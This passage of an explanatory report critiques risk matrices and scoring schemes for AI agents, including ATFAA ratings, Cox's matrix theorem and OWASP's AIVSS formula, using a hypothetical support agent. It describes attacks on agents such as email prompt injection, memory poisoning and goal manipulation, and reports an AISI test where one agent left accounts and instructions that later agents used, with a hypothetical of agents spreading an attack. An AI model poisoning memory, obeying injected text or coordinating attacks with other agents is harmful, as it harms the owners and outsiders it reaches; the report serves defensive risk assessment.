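| Chain-of-thought manipulation | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 | 9 |
| Planning and reasoning exploitation | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 | 9 |
| Multi-agent exploitation | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 6 |
| Input-induced behaviour manipulation | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Memory and context manipulation | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
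| Critical system interaction | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Supply chain compromise | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Goal manipulation | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Knowledge base poisoning | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

Multiplying three ratings of 1 to 3 gives only ten different scores from 27 combinations: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 18 and 27. The ten threats receive only four of these scores. Nine threats have an impact of 3, so nearly all the differences come from likelihood and exploitability. It is also unclear what a score means, because Zambare and colleagues call a 9 a high priority in an example that explains the formula, but 9 is the lowest score in their results.

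Exploitability may not belong in the formula as a separate factor. The study defines likelihood as the probability that the threat occurs, and exploitability as how easily an attacker could carry it out, given the access required and the attack's complexity. If a threat occurs only when an attack succeeds, a difficult attack should already have a lower likelihood, and the formula counts the difficulty twice. If likelihood covers only attempts, the two factors are separate, like the two parts of NIST's estimate. The study doesn't specify which meaning applies, and the ranking depends on it, because removing exploitability moves goal manipulation and knowledge base poisoning from joint last to joint first.

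The researchers also ran two tests on a prototype. To test resource exhaustion, they replayed recorded traffic at 10,000 packets per second from a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a system with requests. During the attack, the time between the agent's updates to its readings grew from the usual seven or eight seconds to more than 13 seconds. Elsewhere the paper describes the gap as about 13 times longer, which would be over a minute and a half, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

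To test knowledge base poisoning, the researchers inserted 20 false records of serious attacks into the file where the agent kept its history. The agent concluded that the network was under heavy threat and recorded traffic for longer than usual. The resulting files were very large, which slowed its detection of attacks and used up memory and processing power. This is close to T2, because false entries in stored history changed what the agent did later. But the researchers edited the file by hand, so the test doesn't show how easily an outsider could plant such entries.

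Nothing in the paper suggests that the tests informed the ratings. Zambare and colleagues explain the ratings by each threat's ability to disrupt the agent's functions and spread between layers, and they mark both tested risks as "validated". The tests support the claim that both attacks can cause harm, but they don't measure how likely either is. The poisoning result also fits poorly with the threat's rating, because the researchers conclude that a "low-effort, high-impact" attack is possible on unprotected memory files, yet they rate the exploitability of knowledge base poisoning as low. If they had rated exploitability high, the threat would have scored 27 and tied for first place.

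### The support agent's scores

The owners can multiply each threat's likelihood by its severity. Severity can be either the highest of the three attribute ratings or their equally weighted sum.

| Threat | Likelihood | Highest rating | Likelihood × highest | Sum of ratings | Likelihood × sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1: leaked records | 4 | 4 | 16 | 7 | 28 |
| T2: planted memory | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 18 |
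| T3: faulty bulk update | 3 | 4 | 12 | 5 | 15 |
| T4: untraceable actions | 5 | 4 | 20 | 5 | 25 |

Ranking the threats by their highest rating gives the order T4, T1, T3, T2, while ranking them by the sum gives T1, T4, T2, T3. Even with likelihood included, the choice of rule still determines which threat comes first and which comes last.

T1's lead under the sum depends on its likelihood rating of 4, which assumed about 100 injected emails a year. If far fewer arrive and the likelihood is 3, T1 scores 21 and T4 comes first under both rules. The owners should therefore get a better count of injected emails before they spend long debating which rule to use.

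The owners would gain nothing from adding exploitability. T1 got its 4 because anyone can email the agent at almost no cost, and a high exploitability rating would record the same fact. T3 and T4 have no attacker, so the owners would have to invent a rating for them. With a 3 for T1 and a 1 for T4, T1 would lead by 48 to 20 even under the maximum rule, largely because of a factor that doesn't apply to T4.

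### Why teams use these methods

These methods are attractive because they are fast. The owners could rate their four threats in one meeting, with no test results or incident data, and a larger company could sort a list of 50 in a few days. Rough ratings are also enough for some choices. In ATFAA, for example, exhausting an agent's computing resources is less severe and easier to detect than any of the other eight threats, and six of those are at least as likely, so any sensible rule would rank those six above it.

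The levels also give engineers and managers a shared vocabulary. NIST says qualitative ratings help communicate risks to decision makers, but acknowledges that a short scale makes it hard to rank risks against each other. MAESTRO's deadlines make the levels more concrete, because people who disagree about what "high" means can still agree that the work must happen within two sprints.

Ratings also leave a record that other people can check. NIST advises assessors to write down why each value is high or low and to combine values with a fixed table or function, so that someone else can repeat the assessment. Because Zambare and colleagues published all three factors for every threat in the network-monitoring study, and not just a ranking from 1 to 10, readers can see that knowledge base poisoning came last only because of its exploitability rating. They can then compare that rating with the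 test and find the problem.

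## Where risk matrices put threats in the wrong order

Multiplied ratings and risk matrices often give a higher score or level to a threat that poses no greater risk, even when every input is accurate. The usual way to check the ranking is to compare the threats by expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size.

### A smaller risk with a higher score

Suppose a team knows the exact probability and loss of each threat, with loss measured from 0 (none) to 1 (total). It divides both scales into five equal bins numbered 1 to 5, so bin 1 runs from 0 to 0.2, bin 2 from 0.2 to 0.4, and so on. A threat's score is the product of its two bin numbers.

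| Threat | Probability | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.41 | 0.41 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 0.168 |
| Y | 0.39 | 0.79 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0.308 |

X ranks first, although Y's expected loss is nearly twice as large. The bin numbers don't show that X is just above the lower edge of both its bins, while Y is just below the upper edge of both of its.

The error between these two cells can't exceed a factor of two, but elsewhere it has no limit. A threat with a probability of 0.01 and a loss of 0.9 scores 1 × 5 = 5, and its expected loss is 0.009. A threat with a probability and a loss of 0.39 each scores only 2 × 2 = 4, but its expected loss is 0.152, about 17 times as large.

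### Cox's three conditions

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox asked what a matrix would need in order to get at least the extremes right. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains his three conditions, with red for the top risk level and green for the bottom one:

- Weak consistency: every threat in a red cell has a higher expected loss than every threat in a green cell.
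- Betweenness: a line that rises in both probability and loss from a green cell to a red one must cross at least one cell of another colour, so a small increase cannot turn a green threat red.
- Consistent colouring: cells that cover similar expected losses have the same colour, at least if that colour is red or green.

Weak consistency alone prevents a red cell from sharing an edge with a green one. Suppose two such cells did share an edge. The curve of all threats with the same expected loss as the edge's midpoint slopes downwards, because a higher probability makes up for a smaller loss. The edge is vertical or horizontal, so the curve cuts through both cells, and some green threats above it have a higher expected loss than some red threats below it.

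A red cell also cannot lie in the bottom row or the left column, because those cells extend down to a probability or a loss of zero and so include threats with almost no expected loss. A matrix therefore needs at least three colours.

With all three conditions, the whole left column and bottom row must be green, and the second column and second row cannot contain red. For a matrix with three colours and three categories on each axis, only one pattern remains:

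| | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High likelihood | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Medium likelihood | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low likelihood | Green | Green | Green |

The matrix that Stoneburner and colleagues published in 2002 has this pattern. If they had counted a score of 50 as high, the matrix would have failed, because the two cells with that score would have turned red and both touch a green cell. With four categories on each axis, again only one pattern passes, and its four top-right cells are red.

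MAESTRO's risk matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. It rates an unlikely but critical threat as high risk, even though "unlikely" is its lowest likelihood level. If its four likelihood levels and four severity levels were equal bins from 0 to 1, a threat with a probability of 0.01 and a loss of 0.8 would be high risk, with an expected loss of 0.008. A threat with a probability and loss of 0.45 each would be only medium risk, but its expected loss would be 0.20, about 25 times as large.

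Even a matrix that meets Cox's conditions will rank some threats in the wrong order, because the conditions guarantee only that every red threat has a larger expected loss than every green one. In the pattern above, a threat with a probability of 0.3 and a loss of 0.9 is green, and one with 0.35 for both is yellow, yet the green threat's expected loss is more than twice the yellow one's. If threats were spread evenly over the nine cells, only 12 percent of pairs would have one red and one green threat. Cox estimates that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of random pairs, for example less than 10 percent.

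Primatech, a consultancy, replies that teams can avoid reversals by knowing the risk model behind the matrix and carefully mapping the categories to levels. That would work if each category stood for a single value, but when categories cover ranges, the argument about the curve applies to any two neighbouring cells with different levels. Careful design can therefore keep errors away from the extremes but cannot remove them.

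### When a coin toss would do better

Cox showed that a risk matrix can order two threats less accurately than a coin toss when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that likelier threats tend to be milder.

His example uses a matrix with two categories on each axis. A threat is high risk if both ratings are high, medium if only one is, and low if neither is. Suppose each threat's probability and loss add up to 0.75, and each axis is split at 0.5.

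| Probability | Loss | Level | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal, so the threats with the highest expected loss have two middling values and land in the low cell. Every low threat here has an expected loss of at least 0.125 and every medium threat has less, so the matrix ranks every medium threat above low threats that have a higher expected loss.

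In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) expect this kind of correlation in many or most uses of a matrix. Organisations work hardest to prevent their most serious hazards, which makes those hazards rare. The same should be true of agents. A support agent may send a slightly wrong reply every day, but its owners will have taken some care to stop it from deleting the whole database. The owners' four threats don't show the pattern, though a list of 50 probably would.

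Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's worry using Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. They gave each infection a severity between 10 and 100,000 and multiplied it by the infection's frequency. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, and a negative correlation can make a matrix misrank risks. Yet the matrix correctly separated the low risks from the medium ones. Epstein-Barr virus, a medium risk, scored 90, while the highest score among the low risks was 3.

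The researchers found a reversal only after generating extra data points that fitted the same pattern. Two of these were rated medium with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, although TT virus, rated low, had an estimated risk of 10. They conclude that the problem is real but had limited practical scope in these data. The test was small, however, and none of its twelve infections fell in the part of the matrix where errors were most likely.

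An expected loss also depends heavily on the severity assigned to each harm. In these figures, Epstein-Barr virus has 900 times the risk of HIV, because about 90 percent of donors carried it and the researchers rated HIV as only 1,000 times as severe. HIV would need to be rated 900,000 times as severe for the two risks to be equal. So when a matrix and an expected loss disagree, the error may be in the expected loss.

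### What gets lost between the categories

Matrices also give the same rating to very different risks, a fault called range compression. In the blood data, the low category held risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range. The support agent's owners have the same problem in their privacy ratings. They gave T1 a 4 because nobody can take back leaked records, but that reason applies equally to one customer's record and to 200,000.

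Range compression makes it hard to see whether a control has worked. Pickering's *Risk matrices* says that teams usually use a matrix partly to demonstrate that a control is effective, by rating the risk again. With five equal bins, a control that lowers a probability from 0.41 to 0.39 lowers the rating from 3 to 2, while one that lowers it from 0.59 to 0.41, a reduction nine times as large, leaves the rating at 3.

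Doing arithmetic on the ratings is also a mistake, because the numbers on an ordinal scale show only order, and any other numbers in the same order would be equally correct. A guest post published by Wolters Kluwer finds this mistake in guidance from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority. The guidance's numbers imply that a "remote" and "hazardous" event is twice as risky as an "improbable" and "major" one, but nothing in the definitions of those words supports that ratio.

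A ranking can even depend on whether the numbers rise or fall with the risk, as Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, who studied matrices in the oil industry, point out. Suppose the team keeps the same bins but numbers them the other way round, so that 1 is the worst and the lowest score is the most urgent. Threat X still scores 3 × 3 = 9 and threat Y still scores 4 × 2 = 8, but now Y comes first.

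One common fix is a logarithmic scale, where each category covers values a fixed number of times larger than the one below. According to Vatanpour and colleagues, Levine proposed this in 2012 to remedy range compression. The UK's National Risk Register uses such a scale for likelihood. Its five categories run from under 0.2 percent to over 25 percent and grow about fivefold at each step.

If the categories of loss also grow fivefold, one step up either axis multiplies the expected loss by five, so a step up one axis cancels a step down the other. The team should then add the two category numbers, because adding steps on a logarithmic scale corresponds to multiplying the underlying amounts. With the same boundaries on both axes, X and Y would fall into the same cell, so the matrix would rank them equally rather than in the wrong order.

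This repair limits how wrong the order can be. Expected loss can vary within a cell by a factor of up to 25 (5 × 5), so if two threats' sums differ by one, the threat ranked lower can still have the higher expected loss, by a factor of less than five. If the sums differ by two or more, the order is right. This guarantee doesn't hold for the end categories, since the lowest has no lower limit above zero and the highest category of loss may have no upper limit.

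Logarithmic scales do not cure the problem of negative correlation. For such hazards, Levine himself concluded that matrices are "often uninformative and occasionally misleading".

### How people draw and read matrices

Evidence suggests that practitioners often don't know the rules for designing risk matrices and that readers often misunderstand the results, which makes these problems more serious. *The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), the master's thesis that led to the study by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, reviewed 30 papers from the Society of Petroleum Engineers and several risk-management standards. JPT, the society's magazine, reports that most of the papers coloured their matrices inconsistently, and that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones. Many practitioners take the ranges for their categories from their company's best-practice documents because there is no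 scientific method for choosing them.

Describing probabilities in words also causes problems. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked people what probabilities they thought terms such as "very likely" meant. The panel defines these terms as ranges, but people's answers differed considerably from the definitions, even when they had them in front of them. The researchers recommended giving words and numbers together.

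In a risk matrix, the same confusion can arise twice, first when an assessor picks a category and again when a manager reads it. In *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards*, Jensen, Bird and Nichols (2022) look for category names that people with a background in workplace safety can easily tell apart. Better names should help a little, but replacing "likely" with "40 to 70 percent in the coming year" would help the support agent's owners more. They could also check later whether about half of the threats with that rating happened.

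*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments with members of the British public. Participants compared flood risks and answered 18 questions, such as which of two risks a measure had reduced more. In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or a short text. Average scores ranged from 7.2 to 7.75 out of 18. Only the matrix with growing cells led to higher scores than the text, and the difference was small.

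The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the labels on the scales. Some participants saw the numbers 1 to 5 and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the one before. They also varied whether the explanation of each level appeared in a separate legend or directly on the axes (or in the sentences of the text).

| Format | Explanation | Labels 1 to 5 | Labels 1 to 625 |
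|---|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix | Separate legend | 7.6 | 10.3 |
| Standard matrix | On the axes | 7.8 | 10.9 |
| Matrix with growing cells | Separate legend | 7.4 | 10.1 |
| Matrix with growing cells | On the axes | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Text | Separate legend | 7.2 | 10.9 |
| Text | In the sentences | 7.1 | 9.2 |

The labels made by far the largest difference, raising the average from 7.6 to 10.4. Part of the gain came from questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could answer from the new labels with little calculation, but most of it remained when Sutherland and colleagues left those questions out. The matrix itself mattered less, since people who read a text with the new labels and a legend did about as well as people with a matrix.

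A score of 11 out of 18 still means seven wrong answers. The participants were not security engineers, who may do better. However, many companies also show their matrices to managers who rarely use one.

Winton Centre's *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, a leaflet from the Cambridge group behind these experiments, reports that people were biased towards measures that moved a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people showed the strongest bias. The leaflet advises against using colour when the aim is to inform. Together with range compression, this bias could waste money. A team might pay for a control that lowers a probability from 0.41 to 0.39, because the colour changes, and reject one that lowers it from 0.59 to 0.41.

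### What agents add

The faults above apply to any hazard, but several are worse for agents, starting with the choice of a likelihood category. A category such as "once in ten years" relies on a long record of similar systems in similar conditions. Nobody has run an agent like the booking company's for ten years, and the model behind it may change within months. The owners can partly avoid this problem by defining their categories per task instead of per year, because a test on 500 bulk updates can then support a rating directly.

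The worst outcomes may also lie beyond the top category. Suppose the highest category of loss starts at £100,000 and the team treats everything in it as £100,000. A threat with a 1 percent chance of costing £20 million then appears to have an expected loss of £1,000, when the true figure is £200,000. Experience gives some idea of how much harm ordinary software can do, but an agent with access to many tools can do harm that its owners never listed, quickly enough to leave staff little time to step in. A logarithmic scale helps because two more fivefold categories extend it to losses 25 times as large. The scale still has a top category, so an assessor should write down the estimated amount for anything in it.

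Many copies of an agent can share one flaw. Suppose a vendor supplies the booking agent to 700 companies, and each copy has a 1 percent chance of a serious leak in a year. If the leaks are independent, the vendor should expect about seven leaks, and the chance of 20 or more is less than 1 in 20,000. If a single flaw in the shared model would cause all the leaks, there is a 99 percent chance of no leaks and a 1 percent chance of 700. The expected number is still seven, and each company would correctly enter the same likelihood in its matrix in either case. Only the vendor, or an insurer covering many of these companies, would notice the difference, and only if it asked how the failures were related.

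Agents can also influence each other. In AISI's cybersecurity test, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Suppose 1,000 agents in a test can exchange messages, although their developer meant to isolate them. If one agent finds a way to break into an outside company and shares it, hundreds of others might join the attack. Even an accurate estimate of how often an agent working alone attacks an outside company would poorly predict the size of such an attack.

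The best response within a matrix is to give the joint event, such as "many copies fail in the same week", its own row with its own likelihood and severity, so that somebody at least has to think about it.

Rating each threat in a separate row also hides the threats' combined risk. The international standard on risk assessment, as Vatanpour and colleagues quote it, lists among the method's limits that no number of low risks can be counted as a medium one. But if 20 independent threats each have a 5 percent chance of occurring in a given year, the chance that at least one occurs that year is 64 percent.

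For the support agent, the dangerous combination is a faulty bulk update (T3) that the logs fail to record (T4). If T3 has a 20 percent chance of happening each year and the logs miss 8 percent of changes at random, the yearly chance of both is 1.6 percent. If the faults that spoil an update also tend to stop the logging, that chance could approach 20 percent, but the separate ratings for T3 and T4 would stay the same.

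### Leaving room for "unknown"

A standard risk matrix has no category for "we don't know". An assessor without evidence must still pick a cell, and the middle one is tempting. A rating of 3 based on 500 tests then looks the same as a 3 that somebody guessed, and many ratings of new systems will be guesses.

Assessors can state a range instead. *Towards more transparent risk assessment of communicable diseases* recommends intervals for both probability and impact, with the option of adding the most likely value, as in "moderate to high, most likely moderate". In *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz (2025) asked healthcare professionals to rate the same scenarios twice, once in a traditional matrix and once by drawing an area that showed their uncertainty. The two methods gave systematically different results, especially for probability. This is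 good evidence that the format affects the rating, but it doesn't show which rating was more accurate.

Ranges from several experts are harder to combine than single ratings. *A comparative overview of aggregation methods of a graphical risk assessment* compares ways to combine them in a real infrastructure project. No method has become standard, and Kutej and Rass (2026) find in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* that practitioners need more structured guidance on choosing one.

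The support agent's owners can use a simple version that takes each threat's highest attribute rating as its severity and gives its likelihood as a range. These ranges are illustrative, though the ones for T1, T3 and T4 reflect the earlier test figures.

| Threat | Likelihood | Why | Severity | Score | Earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1: leaked records | 3 to 4 | Nobody knows how many injected emails arrive | 4 | 12 to 16 | 16 |
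| T2: planted memory | 1 to 5 | Nobody has tested it | 3 | 3 to 15 | 9 |
| T3: faulty bulk update | 2 to 4 | Only two failures in the test | 4 | 8 to 16 | 12 |
| T4: untraceable actions | 4 to 5 | The sample of past changes was small | 4 | 16 to 20 | 20 |

T4 still ranks first, at worst tied with T1 or T3. Comparing it with those two doesn't require multiplication, because T4 is at least as likely as either and has the same severity rating. T4 also scores above T2, whose highest possible score is 15 against T4's lowest of 16, but that comparison relies on multiplication, which the ratings don't support. The order of T1, T2 and T3 is uncertain, which the earlier single scores of 16, 9 and 12 did not show.

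The owners can also use the ranges to decide what to test next. T2 has the widest range, and a few days of planting false entries in a copy of the agent would narrow it.

### Using a matrix only for screening

Critics and defenders disagree about whether to keep using risk matrices. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, counts 24 problems and wants to replace matrices with fully quantitative methods. Talbot (2018), a practitioner, values them because, in his experience, they keep a workshop on track and prompt a robust discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating. Elsewhere, he objects that critics examine poorly defined matrices in isolation from the inputs people use in practice.

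Vatanpour and colleagues know of no workable alternative to risk matrices for hazards whose frequency and severity nobody has measured, but they would use a matrix as only one input to a decision. They also describe a fix from Alberta, where the drinking-water safety scheme assigns a number to each frequency and severity category in advance, then multiplies a hazard's two numbers to place it in the matrix. This probably avoids results that are worse than chance, but only if the numbers are valid.

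Talbot is right that discussion has value, but a team can have the same discussion about estimated probabilities and losses. Krisper's advice is sound for threats that a team can test, such as T1 and T3. For a long list of untested threats, a matrix can reasonably serve as a first filter, after which the team estimates probabilities and losses for whatever remains. (A filter is also a long way from a budget, which Cox argues a team cannot allocate well from risk categories.)

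The serious mistake in screening is to drop a threat that matters. Cox's conditions make this easy because they turn the whole bottom row green, including threats that are rare but disastrous. A safer filter drops a threat only if its severity is low or moderate and even the top of its likelihood range is low. This filter removes nothing from the owners' short list, since T1, T3 and T4 could each do irreversible harm and T2 might turn out to be very likely. On a list of 50, it would remove the threats that are both mild and rare, so the owners could spend their testing time on the rest.

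## Vulnerability scores adjusted for autonomy

FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Many published flaws already have a CVSS score, so security teams seldom rate a flaw from scratch. CVSS predates AI agents, so OWASP publishes an extension, AIVSS, that raises a flaw's score according to how autonomous the affected agent is.

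### What a CVSS base score measures

A CVSS version 4.0 base score describes the flaw itself. Five of its eleven metrics concern the attack: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, whether it depends on special conditions, what privileges the attacker needs, and whether a user must act. The other six cover harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, first in the vulnerable system and then in any other systems the attack reaches.

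Version 0.5 of OWASP's *AIVSS Scoring System* explains how these answers become a number. CVSS sorts every combination of answers into groups of similar severity, and experts have given each group a score. If a flaw is milder than the worst case in its group, the calculator subtracts a little from the group's score. Scores of 9.0 and above are critical, 7.0 to 8.9 high, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, and anything lower is low.

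A base score is not a risk rating, because it leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and how much the affected system matters to its owner. CVSS covers these with separate threat and environmental metrics. The base score also rates what an attacker could do, so T3, the support agent's faulty bulk update, has no natural score because it involves no attacker. T4 fits only slightly better. OWASP's example of an agent with missing logs gets 5.3, because the only harm CVSS counts is a low loss of integrity in the logs.

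### Why OWASP wanted a separate score

In *Decoding the Future of AI Security*, the project's leader, Huang, argues that traditional scoring systems were designed for conventional software and work poorly for agents. Version 0.8 of AIVSS gives the example of SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into an ordinary input. The flaw might score 8.0, which is high, in a passive reporting tool. OWASP argues that it is far worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor, and would raise the score to critical.

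The concern is reasonable, but CVSS can already account for some of it. Version 4.0 covers harm to connected systems, and OWASP tells assessors to include every system the agent can reach through its tools and other agents. AIVSS then adds points for tools and other agents, so an assessor can easily count the same access twice. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, the agent's link to internal development tools raises the CVSS score and then receives the maximum AIVSS score for both tools and other agents.

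### Ten factors and one formula

*OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. This appears to be the latest version, and Spektion's vendor guide, *AI Security*, still described it as current in mid-2026.

To use version 0.8, an assessor rates ten factors as 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column below gives illustrative ratings for the support agent.

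| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Support agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human approves every action | Acts alone only on non-critical tasks | Acts alone on live or critical systems | 1 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can read and write within tight limits | Broad and powerful | 0.5 |
| Natural language | Structured inputs only | Used for questions, not for actions | Prompts directly drive plans and tools | 1 |
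| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses a few narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Limited variation, strict guardrails | High variation, weak guardrails | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions | 1 |
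| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching | Takes on roles as it runs | 0 |
| Multiple agents | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Part of a complex network | 0 |
| Self-modification | None | Can change its prompts or settings | Can change its tools or run code it writes | 0 |

The support agent's factor sum is 5.0 out of a possible 10. Two equations then turn the CVSS score and the factor sum into an AIVSS score:

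Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP uses 0.97 as the default. It sets this value close to 1.00 because many attacks on agents are written in ordinary language and need no programming, and because attackers can use AI to turn a published demonstration into a real attack. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or missing controls, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones.

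OWASP's most striking example is goal manipulation, in which an attacker gradually steers a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1, because the attack is complex, requires a conversation with the assistant and does little direct harm. The factor sum is 6.5:

Uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1.00 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1

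A low-severity flaw has become a high-severity one, but both inputs are debatable. OWASP gives the assistant a full 1 for self-modification because it "updates its own goal state", but the rubric reserves a 1 for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or that write or run code. A rating of 0.5 seems closer and would lower the score to 6.7, which is medium. The CVSS base score may be too low, though. OWASP noted in version 0.5 that very basic manipulations sometimes work, and that an attacker can hide instructions in material the agent reads instead of talking to it. Accounting for either point could raise the base score.

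### Where the uplift is largest

The uplift is a fraction of the gap between the CVSS score and 10. With a factor sum of 6.5 and the default multiplier, that fraction is 63 percent (0.65 × 0.97) for every flaw. Mild flaws have the widest gap, so they gain the most. Goal manipulation and OWASP's supply chain example have the same factor sum, but goal manipulation gains 5.0 points, while the supply chain example gains 0.4 because it starts at 9.3.

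OWASP describes an agent's capabilities as a "force multiplier", but its formula doesn't work like one. Multiplying goal manipulation's score by 1.63 would raise it only from 2.1 to 3.4, which is still low. OWASP's formula also gives 6.3 to a flaw with a CVSS score of zero, which a multiplier would leave at zero. However, applying a true multiplier to OWASP's ten examples, with a ceiling of 10, would put eight of them at the ceiling, so those eight couldn't be ranked against each other.

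The same arithmetic also raises the lowest possible score. In an agent with a factor sum of 6.5 and no mitigation, no flaw can score below 6.3, so none is rated low. A CVSS score of 1.8 is enough for a high rating and 7.2 for a critical one. A team that has promised to fix every high-severity flaw within a month could therefore have to fix nearly all its flaws in that time.

### The formula on OWASP's ten examples

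Version 0.8 scores one example for each of ten risk categories. The table lists the examples from highest to lowest CVSS score, along with their scores under version 0.5.

| Example | CVSS | Factor sum | Uplift | AIVSS 0.8 | AIVSS 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4, critical | 9.0 | 0.5 | 9.9, critical | 8.7, high |
| Orchestration | 9.4, critical | 9.5 | 0.6 | 10.0, critical | 7.2, high |
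| Supply chain | 9.3, critical | 6.5 | 0.4 | 9.7, critical | 5.0, medium |
| Access control | 8.7, high | 8.0 | 1.0 | 9.7, critical | 7.6, high |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4, high | 7.5 | 1.9 | 9.3, critical | 6.3, medium |
| Cascading failures | 7.1, high | 8.0 | 2.3 | 9.4, critical | 7.1, high |
| Critical systems | 6.9, medium | 7.5 | 2.3 | 9.2, critical | 5.8, medium |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8, medium | 7.5 | 3.1 | 8.9, high | 5.7, medium |
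| Untraceability | 5.3, medium | 6.5 | 3.0 | 8.3, high | 4.8, medium |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1, low | 6.5 | 5.0 | 7.1, high | 3.0, low |

CVSS rates three of the examples critical, three high, three medium and one low. AIVSS 0.8 rates seven critical and three high. The order hardly changes, although OWASP warns that amplification can "significantly reshuffle" it. Only identity impersonation and cascading failures, at 9.3 and 9.4, change places. Amplification also breaks the tie between tool misuse and orchestration, and rounding creates a new tie between supply chain and access control.

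Even that change has no practical effect if users follow OWASP's advice. Because AIVSS scores are ordinal, the document tells users to treat scores within a band as equal, which leaves seven of the ten examples tied for first. A team with time to fix two of them would get more help from CVSS, which at least separates three critical flaws from the rest.

In a December 2025 survey, OWASP's own contributors ranked access control first, with critical systems and goal manipulation close behind, and put cascading failures near the bottom. The formula ranks goal manipulation last and cascading failures fifth. The two rankings aren't quite comparable, because the contributors judged whole categories and the formula scored one mild example of goal manipulation. But OWASP presents the survey as a validation signal, and the results don't support the formula's ranking of these two risks.

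### When the order cannot change

For flaws within a single agent, the ranking may not depend on the ten factors at all. If every flaw has the same factor sum, threat multiplier and mitigation factor, the formula reduces to:

AIVSS = *a* + *b* × CVSS

where *a* and *b* are the same for every flaw and *b* is positive. A higher CVSS score then always means an AIVSS score at least as high. The uplift can push flaws into a higher band, but it cannot put one ahead of another that CVSS rates as more severe.

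The ranking therefore depends heavily on whether the factors describe the agent or the flaw. The rubric describes the agent, such as whether it has long-term memory or can change accounts. If the factors are scored that way, all the flaws in the support agent have the same factor sum of 5.0, and only the threat multiplier and the mitigation factor can reorder them. But OWASP calls the uplift "vulnerability-specific", and the examples rate some factors by their part in the attack. The supply chain example gets a 0 for natural language because the attack works through code, regardless of what language the agent normally understands.

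Rating the flaw makes more sense if the aim is to rank flaws, because an agent's memory matters far more when an attacker plants an entry in it than when an attacker steals a password. But it leaves assessors without a usable rubric, because the definitions of 0, 0.5 and 1 don't describe flaws. In the impersonation example, opacity gets a 1 because the deception is hard to detect, although the rubric defines opacity by whether anyone can trace the agent's decisions. Opacity gets a 1 in all ten examples and autonomy in nine, so those two factors barely distinguish the examples.

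### Equal weights

All ten factors count equally. OWASP defended this simple design in version 0.5, arguing that three levels per factor make ratings easier to repeat and that a transparent formula avoids weights nobody can explain. Both are good reasons, especially for a first version with no data to support it.

Equal weights contradict OWASP's own analysis. Version 0.8 includes a table of the factors that matter most for each kind of risk, but the formula doesn't use it. For memory manipulation, these factors are persistence, context and opacity. If T2, the planted memory entry, has OWASP's CVSS score of 5.8 for memory manipulation, the support agent's factor sum of 5.0 gives it an AIVSS score of 7.8. If the owners then wiped the agent's memory after every session, a false entry could no longer skew answers weeks later, which was the whole threat. Persistence would drop from 1 to 0.5,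 but the score would only fall from 7.8 to 7.6. Giving the agent slightly narrower tools would lower the score by the same amount.

Adding the ratings also treats half a point of autonomy as equal to half a point of self-modification. This kind of arithmetic on ordinal ratings causes problems in risk matrices. OWASP's caveat about ordinal data covers only the final scores, which it says users should not average, but the formula has already added ten ordinal ratings and multiplied the total.

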